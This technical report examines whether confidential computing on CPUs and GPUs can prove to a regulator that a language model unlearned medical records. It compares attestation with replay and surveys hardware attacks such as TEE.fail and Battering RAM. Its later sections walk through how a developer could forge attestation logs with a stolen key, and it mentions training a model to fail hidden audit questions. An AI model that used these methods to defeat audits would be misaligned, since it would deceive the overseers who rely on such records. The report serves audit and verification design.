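When a data owner asks for a record to be deleted, the enclave removes the record's fingerprint and discards every sub-model the record influenced. If the host supplies the deleted record again during retraining, the program finds no fingerprint for it and rejects it.

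In the proving layer, the enclave signs the filter, then the retrained sub-model together with the filter, and later each prediction together with the sub-model's hash. The enclave checks the earlier sub-models itself, so the owner has to verify only the last one, however many stages the program repeated. A second enclave can monitor the predictions for the owner and report any that come from the wrong model.

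Weng and colleagues tested the system on one shard of 56,073 shopping records with a two-layer network. The filter and the list took up about 3 megabytes, compared with 135 megabytes for the data and sub-models that SISA needs anyway. Adding, finding or removing a fingerprint took less than 0.04 microseconds, compared with 6.3 to 12.6 microseconds using a Merkle tree. The filter had a false-positive rate of about 0.3 percent, so the list also marks deleted records. Saving and restoring sub-models took negligible time compared with training. Deletions from early slices took longest because the program repeated more stages.

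A developer with a large language model could not simply adopt this system, because SISA has to be in place before the original training. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example is a single model trained on everything at once. Weng and colleagues exclude side channels and attacks that redirect a running program, assume that the enclave's code has no bugs, and don't try to keep the data secret from the server.

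They left GPUs to future work. Earlier systems sent calculations from an enclave to an unprotected GPU and then checked the results, either by repeating a sample of the calculations or with algebraic tests that require a different number format and can affect accuracy. These checks are less necessary when the GPU runs in confidential-computing mode, because it can then be part of the protected area. *PAL\*M* comes closest to attesting unlearning on a GPU, because it attests fine-tuning on an H100 and approximate unlearning is technically a kind of fine-tuning. No published system appears to connect original training, unlearning and served answers on GPUs.

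Eisenhofer and colleagues use cryptographic proofs instead of trusted hardware. Their server proves that it trained the model on a given dataset, that it later ran an agreed unlearning method, and that the deleted record isn't in the new dataset. It has to repeat this for every later update, so it can't put the record back unnoticed unless it adds the same data under a new identifier. The user doesn't have to trust a chip maker, but the proofs have been practical only for linear and logistic regression and small neural networks. The proof system they used, Spartan, needed 86 gigabytes of memory to prove one multiplication of two 512-by-512 matrices, according to Weng and colleagues. One training step of the example model involves many far larger multiplications.

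### Retraining and approximate unlearning

What the regulator can conclude from a valid signature depends on the unlearning method.

| | Retraining without the records | Approximate unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random, from a logged seed | The served model |
| Use of the medical records | None | The program reads them to counteract them |
| What a valid record shows | The program produced the new weights without the records | The program applied the declared method to the served model |
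| What the auditor still has to test | Whether the same information came from elsewhere | How much the model still knows |

For retraining, the attested program should generate the starting weights itself and check that no training file contains an entry from the hospital's list. It should also accept no input from the old model, because developers sometimes train new models on text that older ones wrote, and that text may repeat a patient's details.

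Information about a deleted record can also survive honest retraining. *Forget Unlearning* shows that even retraining from scratch doesn't guarantee the record's privacy when people choose deletions in response to published models. Suppose one patient's unusual record makes the model give strange answers about a rare disease, and other patients with the disease see those answers and have their own records deleted. If the first patient's record is later deleted too, the absence of the other records still reveals something about it. *Forget Unlearning* adds that methods that save partial results, such as SISA, can leak deleted information over a series of releases. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that some SISA algorithms fail its formal definition of unlearning. Weng and colleagues exclude deletions made in response to published models.

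Approximate methods leave more to test. One of them, amnesiac unlearning, subtracts the changes that a record d caused during the original training. Eisenhofer and colleagues write it as

> θ′ = θ − Σₑ Δₑ,d

where θ is the old weights, θ′ the new ones, and Δₑ,d the change that the record caused in pass e. This removes the record's direct effect. But every later example trained a model that the record had already altered, so the changes from those examples still depend on it. The method also requires the developer to have saved the changes during the original training. If no attested log from that time contains their hashes, the developer could subtract anything.

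The program in the medical-records case instead raises the model's error on the records. This may erase the information or only teach the model not to repeat it when asked directly.

### Old copies of the model

No attestation of the run can show that the developer deleted the old weights. Weng and colleagues exclude copies of data and models from their analysis, citing the cost of storage, but the example model's 140 gigabytes fit on one inexpensive drive.

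Signed answers from the served model partly solve the problem, because customers can tell which weights produced them. But the signatures don't rule out the developer using the old model internally or selling it under another name. A stronger guarantee is possible if the weights have never left a TEE unencrypted, because an attested program could then erase the only decryption key and make every encrypted copy useless. The developer in the example trained the model on ordinary servers, so the regulator has to rely on inspections and penalties instead.

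### Scanning the training text for paraphrases

The training text may also contain information from the medical records in different words, such as in a news report about one of the patients. A check for exact copies won't find this, but an attested program can look for passages similar to the records without showing the text or the records to the auditor.

The program could first search for long runs of words that a passage and a record share. To find paraphrases, it could use a second model that converts each passage and record into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Checking 5,000 records against a million passages takes five billion comparisons, or about ten trillion simple calculations if each list has 1,024 numbers. A modern GPU can do these in seconds, but converting the passages takes longer. The log should contain the hashes of the scanning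 program, the second model, the text and the records, along with the similarity threshold and the number of matches.

For retraining, the program scans the new training set and removes the matches before the first step. For approximate unlearning, it must scan the text that trained the old model, because the unlearning run uses only a small sample of ordinary text. The developer then adds the matches to the forget set. The hospital should approve these additions and commit to the enlarged set before the run.

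A clean scan doesn't prove that no paraphrases remain. To estimate how many the scan misses, the auditor can hide 100 paraphrases of its own in a copy of the text. If the scan finds 90 of them, it probably misses about a tenth of similar ones. It may miss a much larger share of kinds the auditor didn't think of, such as translations.

### Testing the model in a TEE

An attested evaluation can reveal knowledge that survived the procedure. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, because a developer who saw them could train the model to fail exactly those. A TEE lets both keep their secrets:

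1. The auditor reads the source code of the evaluation program, checks the CPU and GPU reports, and sends the questions encrypted with the virtual machine's public key.
2. The program loads the weights and stops unless their hash is 8d15.
3. The program asks the questions and signs the score together with the hashes of the weights, questions and settings.

As in *Attestable Audit*, the auditor relies on the source code for the reported hash of the weights. The auditor should also check in that code that the program can't send the questions to the developer.

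The choice of questions matters more than the signature. Suppose the auditor picks 200 questions at random from a large set about facts that appear only in the medical records, and the model answers none correctly. The auditor can then say with 95 percent confidence that the model would correctly answer fewer than 1.5 percent of the whole set. This holds only for questions in that form, and the model might still reveal the facts if someone reworded the questions or fine-tuned the model first.

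The program should therefore run harder tests as well. It can compare the model's error on the medical records with its error on similar records that the hospital never released. If the error on the medical records is clearly lower, the model probably still retains information from them. A much higher error is suspicious too, because a model that had never been trained on the records would have about the same error on both sets. The program can also fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on half of the records and test it on the other half. If the copy recovers details that it couldn't have inferred from the first half, the unlearning program had only hidden them.

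Xue and colleagues warn that providers may present only the verification results that make them look compliant. The developer should therefore have to register every evaluation before it starts, as with training runs, and the auditor should use new questions each time.

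## What confidential-computing mode costs, compared with replay

Attestation slows the run down, and the developer pays for the extra time. Ordinary replay doesn't slow the run, but the auditor has to repeat some or all of it. To compare the two, we need to know how much time encryption adds to the run. That depends mostly on how much data and how many commands move into and out of each GPU.

### Where the time goes

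A GPU in confidential-computing mode does arithmetic about as fast as usual, because the data it works on are already decrypted in its protected memory. It loses time when commands or data cross an encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured this on B200s by running the same work on the same machine with the mode on and off.

The first slowdown is in the commands the CPU sends to start each kernel on the GPU. In confidential-computing mode, starting a kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and about 31 microseconds with all eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. If a training step starts 20,000 kernels on each GPU, this adds between 0.25 and 0.55 seconds. That is at most 2 to 4 percent of a 14-second step, because the CPU can often send the next commands while the GPU is still working on earlier ones.

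Slow commands matter more for small jobs, whose kernels finish sooner. In a test that imitated a language model producing a token, each step started about 181 kernels and took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. The difference almost disappeared when the program recorded the whole sequence in advance as a CUDA graph and submitted it with a single command.

Copies between the CPU and the GPU are also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. Adding threads doesn't help, because only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. With sixteen threads, copying to the GPU slowed from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

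A normal training step sends little over the slow link besides the next batch of text, so the link mainly slows loading the model and saving checkpoints. At 3.5 gigabytes per second, loading one of the example's full checkpoints after a crash would take 35 seconds instead of the 12 calculated earlier. The slowdown is greater if the GPUs are short of memory, because programs then often keep the optimizer's state in the CPU's memory. At every step, they copy the gradients (the changes to the weights computed from the batch) out and the new weights back. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 17.5 gigabytes each way per GPU, which would take 3.5 seconds per step at 10 gigabytes per second, compared with about 0.7 seconds on an unencrypted link.

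For large models, the biggest slowdown is in the traffic between GPUs. Encrypting NVLink reduced its bandwidth by 11 to 18 percent, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying. For all-reduce, the operation in which GPUs add up their partial results, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 10 percent, but the speeds they list, 185 and 156 gigabytes per second, differ by 16 percent. Very small messages took about four times as long, 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

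### Measurements on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid then timed training steps on a server with eight B200s:

| Model | Ordinary mode | Confidential-computing mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

FP8 stores each number in one byte instead of the two bf16 uses. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so its steps are shorter.

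Asad and Grunseid put the training slowdown at 10 to 13 percent, which leaves out the FP8 result. They attribute all the extra time to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which they say takes up a larger share of a step when FP8 makes the arithmetic faster. But in their test FP8 was slower than bf16 even in ordinary mode. If the GPUs had spent the entire step exchanging data, an 18 percent loss of bandwidth would still have lengthened it by only 22 percent. Something else, such as slower commands or small messages, probably contributed. They recommend bf16 for confidential training, and a developer who prefers FP8 should time it first.

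These figures are the most relevant to the medical-records case, but they come from a single machine. Asad and Grunseid tested their company's own models, so others can't repeat the test exactly. The company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing and has an interest in low overhead figures, although they did publish the unfavourable FP8 result. Small mistakes can also distort such tests. One of their early runs, on a GPU that earlier programs had left in a bad state, showed 16 percent overhead for a job whose real overhead was 2 percent. They restarted the machine before each run they report.

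The reported times exclude start-up and attestation. Both happen once per run, so even if together they took an hour, they would add only eight GPU-hours on this server.

The regulator may also want signed answers from the unlearned model, which the developer has to serve from a TEE. Serving from a TEE slowed a model with 229 billion weights by about 3 percent on eight B200s. On four, the slowdown was 1.5 percent, because fewer GPUs had to exchange data. Those results required well-configured software. With an unmodified version of SGLang, a common program for serving models, a small model on one GPU slowed by 34 to 39 percent. SGLang normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential-computing mode the GPU had to wait for the copy. On another model, a patch that moved the copying to a separate thread reduced the slowdown to below 1 percent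 for most workloads.

### Why older GPUs fare worse

The overhead on the older H100 looks very different. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with confidential computing as without it, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. At the average rate, attesting a run of 1,000 GPU-hours would take 7,680 extra GPU-hours, far more than replaying it would.

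They studied distributed data parallel training, in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs must average their gradients at every step to keep the copies identical. They do this in a ring. Each GPU splits its gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs and passes pieces to its neighbour, which adds its own values. With n GPUs, it takes n − 1 rounds to add up the pieces and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. In every round, each GPU has to encrypt one piece and decrypt another. PyTorch also divides the gradients into k groups and sends each group around the ring as soon as it is ready, so the number of encryptions and decryptions per GPU and step is

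> 4k(n − 1)

With four GPUs, this gives 60 for ResNet-50, which has 5 groups, and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL, which has 142. Sending many small groups normally saves time because the GPUs can exchange one group while they calculate the next. With encryption, each group adds work that can't overlap with the calculation.

Blackwell's encryption hardware can work at close to NVLink's full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Lee and colleagues used the GPU's ordinary processors to encrypt the traffic. AES-GCM's encryption splits easily among their threads, but each step in calculating its tag normally depends on the result from the previous block. Lee and colleagues had to split long messages into chunks with separate tags to speed up the tag calculation.

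Their figures are estimates of how much encryption would slow training, because NVIDIA hadn't released a driver that encrypted traffic between several GPUs. They wrote their own encryption kernels and compared training times with those on a real H100 in confidential-computing mode. The times differed by up to 16 percent for image models and by 1.3 percent on average for language models. That comparison used one GPU, so it couldn't test the traffic between GPUs, which causes most of the slowdown. Because of limited memory, they also gave each GPU only one example per step when training GPT-2 XL. Each step therefore involved little computation, and encryption took up an unusually large share of the time.

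When Lee and colleagues enlarged the groups from 44 to about 430 megabytes, the number of exchanges per step fell from 145 to 9, and GPT-2 XL's training time fell from 41.6 to 3.03 times what it was without encryption. They also measured an overhead of 21 percent on two GPUs with fully sharded training, which splits the weights among the GPUs. That setup is closer to the medical-records case, because the 70-billion-parameter model is too big for each H100 to hold a full copy.

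A developer with H100s has two ways to use several of them at once. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that protected traffic between H100s has to go through the host, over slow PCIe links. The alternative, Protected PCIe, is faster because NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption, but the developer could tamper with the traffic between GPUs.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower overhead for the H100, below 7 percent for most language-model queries and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to fit on one GPU. The tests measured models answering queries on a single GPU, with no traffic between GPUs, so they don't show the overhead of training on eight.

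### Runs across many machines

Developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs spread across many servers. Ordinarily, GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read data straight from one GPU's memory and send it to a GPU in another server. Confidential-computing mode blocks this because the network card is outside the protected area.

A run can still span several servers, but data sent between their GPUs must pass through the virtual machine on each server. The sending GPU encrypts the data for its own virtual machine, which decrypts them and re-encrypts them for the network. The receiving virtual machine decrypts them and re-encrypts them for its GPU. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPUs to become the main bottleneck in such runs.

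If the developer trains two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, each on its own eight-GPU server, and averages their gradients after every step, each GPU must send 17.5 gigabytes and receive as much per step. At 10 gigabytes per second, with one CPU core handling both directions, this takes 3.5 seconds, not counting network encryption. With GPUDirect RDMA and a network card that carries 50 gigabytes per second each way, it would take 0.35 seconds. With many servers, both times would nearly double. The developer could exchange gradients less often by processing more text in each step, but this changes the training program and may change the resulting model.

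Nobody appears to have published measurements of a confidential training run across several B200 servers. Asad and Grunseid used one machine, and Lee and colleagues used at most eight GPUs. The 11 to 13 percent figure therefore can't be applied to a large cluster.

GPUDirect RDMA was still unavailable in confidential-computing mode on Blackwell in mid-2026. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed it as incompatible, separately from features that might be added later. The *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) also lists it as unsupported, and Asad and Grunseid found it blocked in their 2026 tests. They expect TDISP, the protocol behind Blackwell's direct access to the virtual machine's memory, to solve this. If the network card also supported TDISP, it and the GPU could both join the protected area and exchange data directly. The hardware and drivers for this weren't yet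 available for their server.

Vera Rubin's encrypted links connect all 72 GPUs in a rack instead of 8, and NVIDIA now lists the rack as in full production. A run on several racks would still need a network, and we can't infer from the encryption inside each rack that GPUs in different racks can exchange data directly.

Whether unlearning can realistically run on one server depends on the method. The approximate method in the medical-records case can, because the weights, optimizer state and gradients take up about 1,120 gigabytes and eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. Retraining from scratch would take too long. If the original training text contained 15 trillion tokens, retraining on eight B200s at the speed that Asad and Grunseid measured would take about 45 years, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token.

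### A run of 1,000 GPU-hours

A run that takes 1,000 GPU-hours in ordinary mode takes 125 hours on a server with eight B200s. At an overhead of 11 to 13 percent, attestation adds about 110 to 130 GPU-hours. Replaying the whole run on the same type of server adds 1,000.

| Method | Extra GPU-hours for the developer | GPU-hours for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation, at 11 to 13 percent | 110–130 | None |
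| Attestation, FP8 | 240 | None |
| Replay of the whole run, with a tolerance | None | 1,000 |
| Replay of a 12 percent sample, with a tolerance | None | 120 |
| Exact replay of the whole run, with a rounding record | 380 | 1,690 |

The last row is only a rough estimate of the extra time an exact match would take, because Srivastava and colleagues measured it when fine-tuning GPT-2 on much older GPUs.

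The auditor could replay 11 to 13 percent of the run, or two or three of the twenty segments, for the price of attestation. By the sampling formula given earlier, that sample would probably expose a developer who invented half the run, but would usually miss a single false segment. An attested log covers every segment for the same price, provided the hardware and the measured software are sound.

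Logging also takes time. Hashing twenty full checkpoints while the GPUs wait takes about 78 minutes, or 10 GPU-hours. That is 1 percent of a 1,000-GPU-hour run, but the unlearning run in the example is probably much shorter. Suppose each of its steps processes as much text as a step of the 41-billion-parameter model, and the time per step is proportional to the number of weights. Its 1,000 steps would then take about 6.6 hours, or 53 GPU-hours. Confidential-computing mode would add 7 GPU-hours, so the hashing would add more time than the encryption unless the developer hashed the checkpoints in the background. A full replay would also take 53 GPU-hours, which most regulators could afford if they had access to a suitable server.

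### What the GPU-hours leave out

The auditor may not have such a server, and a regulator who investigates only a few cases a year would leave one idle most of the time. Renting a server avoids this but puts the medical records and the weights on a cloud company's machine. To replay the full run, the auditor also has to receive 19.6 terabytes of checkpoints, a transfer that takes more than four hours at 10 gigabits per second. It may also need a secure building and an agreement with the hospital. With attestation, the auditor avoids all of this.

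Attestation requires more preparation from the developer, who must build a reproducible virtual-machine image, find firmware and drivers that work together, and write the logging software. For a small run, this work can cost more than the GPUs. If a GPU-hour costs $4 and an engineer's hour costs $100, attesting the run of 1,000 GPU-hours takes about 880 fewer GPU-hours than full replay and saves about $3,520, which pays for about 35 hours of engineering. A developer may therefore lose money by attesting one run but can save a lot by using the same image for fifty. Replay also requires some engineering, to keep the log and set the tolerance.

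The developer may also have to reserve more GPUs than the run needs. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its software for Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage servers, all GPUs on a server must be in confidential-computing mode if any are, and a confidential virtual machine that uses more than one GPU must take every GPU on the server. On an eight-GPU server managed this way, a run that needs four GPUs occupies all eight, which doubles its cost if the other four sit idle.

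Programmers also lose some tools they use to make training faster. According to NVIDIA's guide, the protected mode blocks profilers such as Nsight Systems, which show how long each kernel takes, and makes the GPU's built-in event timers inaccurate. Asad and Grunseid found that these timers could return negative times. Some programs use the timers to choose the fastest version of each kernel, so these programs may choose a slow one without anyone noticing.

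The developer can avoid this by tuning the program in ordinary mode and fixing the kernel choices in the image before the auditor measures it. But if the attested run is slow, the developer has to diagnose it without a profiler or try to reproduce the problem on an unprotected machine.

### Deciding before or after the run

Attestation has to be set up before the run, so the developer bears its overhead even if nobody ever asks for the record. The auditor spends no compute on replay until someone demands it. If auditors replay one run in twenty in full, replay adds an average of 50 GPU-hours per 1,000-GPU-hour run, less than half of what attesting every run would add. Replay uses more compute than attestation when auditors repeat more than about one run in eight or nine. This comparison leaves out the storage needed for replay, which requires the developer to keep the checkpoints and data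 for every run that an auditor might choose.

A regulator who learns of a suspicious run only afterwards can check it only by replay, and only if the developer kept the necessary records. In the medical-records case, the regulator can require attestation when it orders the unlearning run, but not for the original training, which has already happened.

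## Physical attacks and side channels

Attestation uses less computing than a full replay, but this is no advantage if the developer can forge the record. By the end of October 2025, university researchers had published three attacks on servers with confidential computing, each using equipment that cost $1,000 or less. In two of them, the researchers extracted keys that sign attestation reports. All three require someone to install a device inside the server. A cloud company can keep strangers out of its data centres, but the developer in the medical-records case owns the server and can open it at any time.

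### When the server's owner is the suspect

Confidential computing mainly protects customers from a cloud company, which would risk its business by tampering with their memory and has little interest in how one training run turns out. A developer under audit cares a lot about the result, controls the server's software, and has as much time as they need. Cheating may also save them a lot of money. At $4 per GPU-hour, the 45 years of retraining on eight B200s estimated earlier would cost about $12.6 million, so the price of the equipment for a physical attack wouldn't deter them.

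An attack on the server can do two kinds of harm. If the medical records or the weights leak, the patients or the developer suffer, but the record of the run is still true. If a signing key leaks, whoever has it can produce false records. A developer who rents a server has reason to worry about leaked weights. On the developer's own server, hiding the weights from the machine's owner achieves nothing, and the secrets that matter are those the developer must not learn:

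| Secret | Where it is | What the developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The CPU's attestation key | Main memory (Intel) or a separate security processor (AMD) | Sign reports for software that never ran in a TEE |
| The log's signing key | The virtual machine's memory | Sign a false log |
| The keys for the link to the GPU | The virtual machine's memory | Change batches and commands on their way to the GPU |
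| The auditor's test questions | The virtual machine's memory | Train the model to fail them |

### Records that don't depend on secrecy

A record could still be sound if the machine's owner could read everything in the TEE except the attestation key, but change nothing. Tramèr and colleagues used this idea in Sealed-Glass Proofs, an earlier design that *ExclaveFL* summarises. Their program runs in a transparent enclave, whose memory the owner can inspect. But Intel SGX keeps the attestation key in another enclave on the same processor, with the same protection, so an attacker who can read one enclave may be able to read the other.

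*ExclaveFL* tries to close this gap with "exclaves", which protect a program from interference but contain no secrets. The attestation key stays in a separate security processor that software can't read. After each operation, such as cleaning a dataset or training on it, that processor signs hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. In tests on AMD hardware, training speed fell by less than 12 percent. The full design requires changes to AMD's firmware, so the tests used a virtual TPM instead, which is slightly less secure.

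The unlearning log described earlier does depend on a secret, because the software signs it with a key in the virtual machine's memory. The developer could avoid this by having the hardware sign a fresh report for every chain value. At the speed Duddu and colleagues measured on SGX, signing reports for all 25 entries in the sample log would take less than a second in total.

On AMD processors, this change would still leave one secret in memory, the communication keys that a virtual machine uses to prove its identity to the security processor. Someone who read those keys could request reports in the virtual machine's name. Exclaves would replace the keys with a page of memory that only the virtual machine and the security processor can access.

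The GPU is harder to protect because the keys for the PCIe link are also in the virtual machine's memory. A developer who learned these keys could replace a batch of medical records with harmless text and compute a valid tag for it. The GPU would then train on the wrong data, so here a loss of secrecy leads directly to a false result.

Integrity can therefore remain intact after a leak only if the attestation key stays secret, nobody can change the protected memory, and no other part of the system depends on a secret. The published attacks show that the first two conditions fail on some widely used processors.

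### Three attacks on server memory

A server's main memory consists of removable modules outside the CPU. The attackers put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot. The CPU encrypts protected data before sending it to the module, so only encrypted values pass through the interposer.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the encryption always produces the same encrypted value for the same data at the same address, as long as the key doesn't change. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at a certain address, an observer who has once seen the encrypted value for "yes" will recognise it whenever it returns, without decrypting it. Programs that create signatures look up values in memory that depend on secret numbers, and an attacker who recognises those values can work out the signing key.

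Researchers had spied on memory modules before. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, used the addresses that a program requested, which the CPU doesn't encrypt, to learn what the program was doing. Earlier work put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*. The attacks of 2025 are much cheaper:

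| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Technology attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Observes memory traffic | Redirects memory traffic | Observes memory traffic |
| What the researchers obtained | An SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory, including the ability to change it | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

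Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they built the interposer from second-hand electronics. They extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Someone with the key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without SGX's protection, the researchers explain in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025).

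Battering RAM changes memory as well as reading it. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the device, which KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. According to The Hacker News (2025), it behaves normally while the server starts and passes every check. It later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt the encrypted contents or restore old ones. SecurityWeek notes that the same researchers had attacked AMD's protection a year earlier with $10 of equipment.

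Laminator hashes each file while copying it into protected memory, but this safeguard works only if the copy can't change. On a server with a Battering RAM device, a developer might restore the memory's earlier contents after the software had hashed the medical records. The log would contain the records' correct hash, but the program would train on different data. This attack needs no signing key, so a separate security processor wouldn't prevent it.

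TEE.fail extends WireTap to DDR5, the memory in servers that run the newest confidential virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues attacked fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system to steer and time the program under attack. This would be difficult for an outsider, but the developer already has that control.

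On the Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that Intel certifies for each processor. Intel rated that machine "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. With the key, they could sign reports for TDX virtual machines that had no protection.

On the AMD machine, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it can't hide memory traffic from a device attached to the memory bus. These weren't AMD's attestation keys, but the key that signs the unlearning log is the same kind of secret and is just as exposed.

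The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation without using a protected GPU, by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The virtual machine is supposed to notice this, because its software obtains and checks the GPU report. However, the researchers point out in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* that NVIDIA's system relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so forging the CPU report also defeats the GPU attestation.

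### What the developer could do with a stolen key

Suppose the developer has extracted an attestation key from an Intel server. They add some noise to W₀ on an ordinary machine and write a log that claims 1,000 steps of unlearning. They collect eight genuine GPU reports from an otherwise idle server, then use the stolen key to sign a CPU report containing the measurement the auditor expects, the auditor's nonce and a hash of the GPU reports. The signatures, certificates and hash chain are all correct. They can invent the checkpoint hashes, as long as nobody asks for the files.

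The developer could buy a second-hand processor, take as long as needed to extract its key, and use that key on a different server to sign reports for any number of false runs, unless the auditor checks which processor signed the report. The developer needs to succeed only once, because the key remains usable until Intel revokes it or an update replaces it.

A forger still needs the nonce and the expected measurement, but neither would stop the developer from forging the record, because the auditor gives the developer the nonce and the measurement comes from the developer's own image.

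### What Intel and AMD say about physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't dispute these results. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel confirms that both methods can reach SGX attestation keys. It considers such attacks outside the scope of its memory encryption, which it says offers limited secrecy and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. Intel therefore didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, and it kept the same position after TEE.fail.

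AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD doesn't plan to provide a fix for this attack.

This position is reasonable for a cloud customer, who can choose a company with guarded buildings. But an auditor can't rely on a valid report if the developer could have opened the server, and the manufacturers don't claim otherwise. "UpToDate" means that a processor has the latest fixes, and no fix exists for these attacks. Demanding newer firmware therefore won't help, and the auditor needs separate evidence about who had access to the machine.

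### Later attacks and fixes

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD again called the attack out of scope, but on 2 December 2025 it released updates for several EPYC processors as an extra precaution. An auditor should insist on these updates because the security processor creates and signs AMD's attestation reports.

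A more serious result followed in May 2026. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation keys using software alone. They attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives the keys from a root seed in the chip's fuses, so that old firmware can't pose as new firmware. In simplified form, each version's seed is the hash of the next version's:

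> sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

The root seed is s₂₅₅, and firmware version i receives only sᵢ. Version 20 can compute s₁₉ by hashing s₂₀, but it can't reverse the hash to find s₂₁. An attacker who breaks into version 20 should therefore be unable to sign a report as version 21.

Shen and Qin got around this by obtaining the root seed. They installed old firmware through the server's remote management controller, without opening the case, and exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then found that the chip stops software from reading the seed's fuses but doesn't properly stop it from writing to them, and used this to recover the seed. Anyone with the seed can compute the keys for every version and forge a report for any of them.

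AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* covers the first part of the attack and states that this part doesn't work on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. That protects a customer whose server stays up to date, but the server's owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed, and sign reports that show the newest version. When Shen and Qin disclosed the second part, AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" because the attack depends on the earlier flaw.

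The auditor should reject all reports from Milan processors unless it knows the machine's full history, because requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't solve the problem. Shen and Qin didn't demonstrate the attack on later generations. Their result also weakens the case for exclaves, since *ExclaveFL* assumes that extracting keys from the security processor requires an advanced physical attack, but on Milan an administrator can do it with the right software.

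Software attacks can also damage integrity without revealing any secret. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw on some Zen 5 products that lets an administrator change how the processor routes certain memory accesses. AMD rates the flaw's impact as high on integrity and none on secrecy, and has released or scheduled fixes. Fixes for software flaws usually raise a version number in the attestation report, so the auditor can check that they are installed, but it can't use the report to detect an interposer.

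Shen and Qin also list side channels that require no device in the server. Researchers have extracted cryptographic secrets from confidential virtual machines by reading the processor's performance counters and power measurements. AMD's newer processors restrict what the host can learn from the counters. In the unlearning run, these attacks again mainly threaten the log's signing key, so the software should use the key as rarely as possible or let the hardware sign instead.

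### What leaks from the GPU

Nobody appears to have published an attack that extracts an H100's or B200's own attestation key. But the GPU leaks some information through timing, in addition to the readable message headers described earlier.

Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) between the CPU and the GPU System Processor over the life of a virtual machine. The transfers ranged from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Size had little effect on transfer time up to 256 bytes, because the command itself took most of the time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could distinguish them from small ones without decrypting anything. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and either making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

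These transfers manage the GPU and don't include the batches of medical records, which the copy engines move. The experiment showed that transfer sizes leak, but it didn't show that anyone could recover a record or a weight from them. The leak also doesn't help a developer forge anything, so it matters more to a hospital whose data are on a rented server.

An interposer can't reach the GPU's memory, which is inside the chip package and has no slot where one could be inserted. The memory is unencrypted because NVIDIA assumes that opening the package is impractical. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company protecting a customer's data, but a developer with thousands of GPUs could afford to destroy several while trying. On Hopper servers, the unencrypted NVLink connections between GPUs are probably an easier target.

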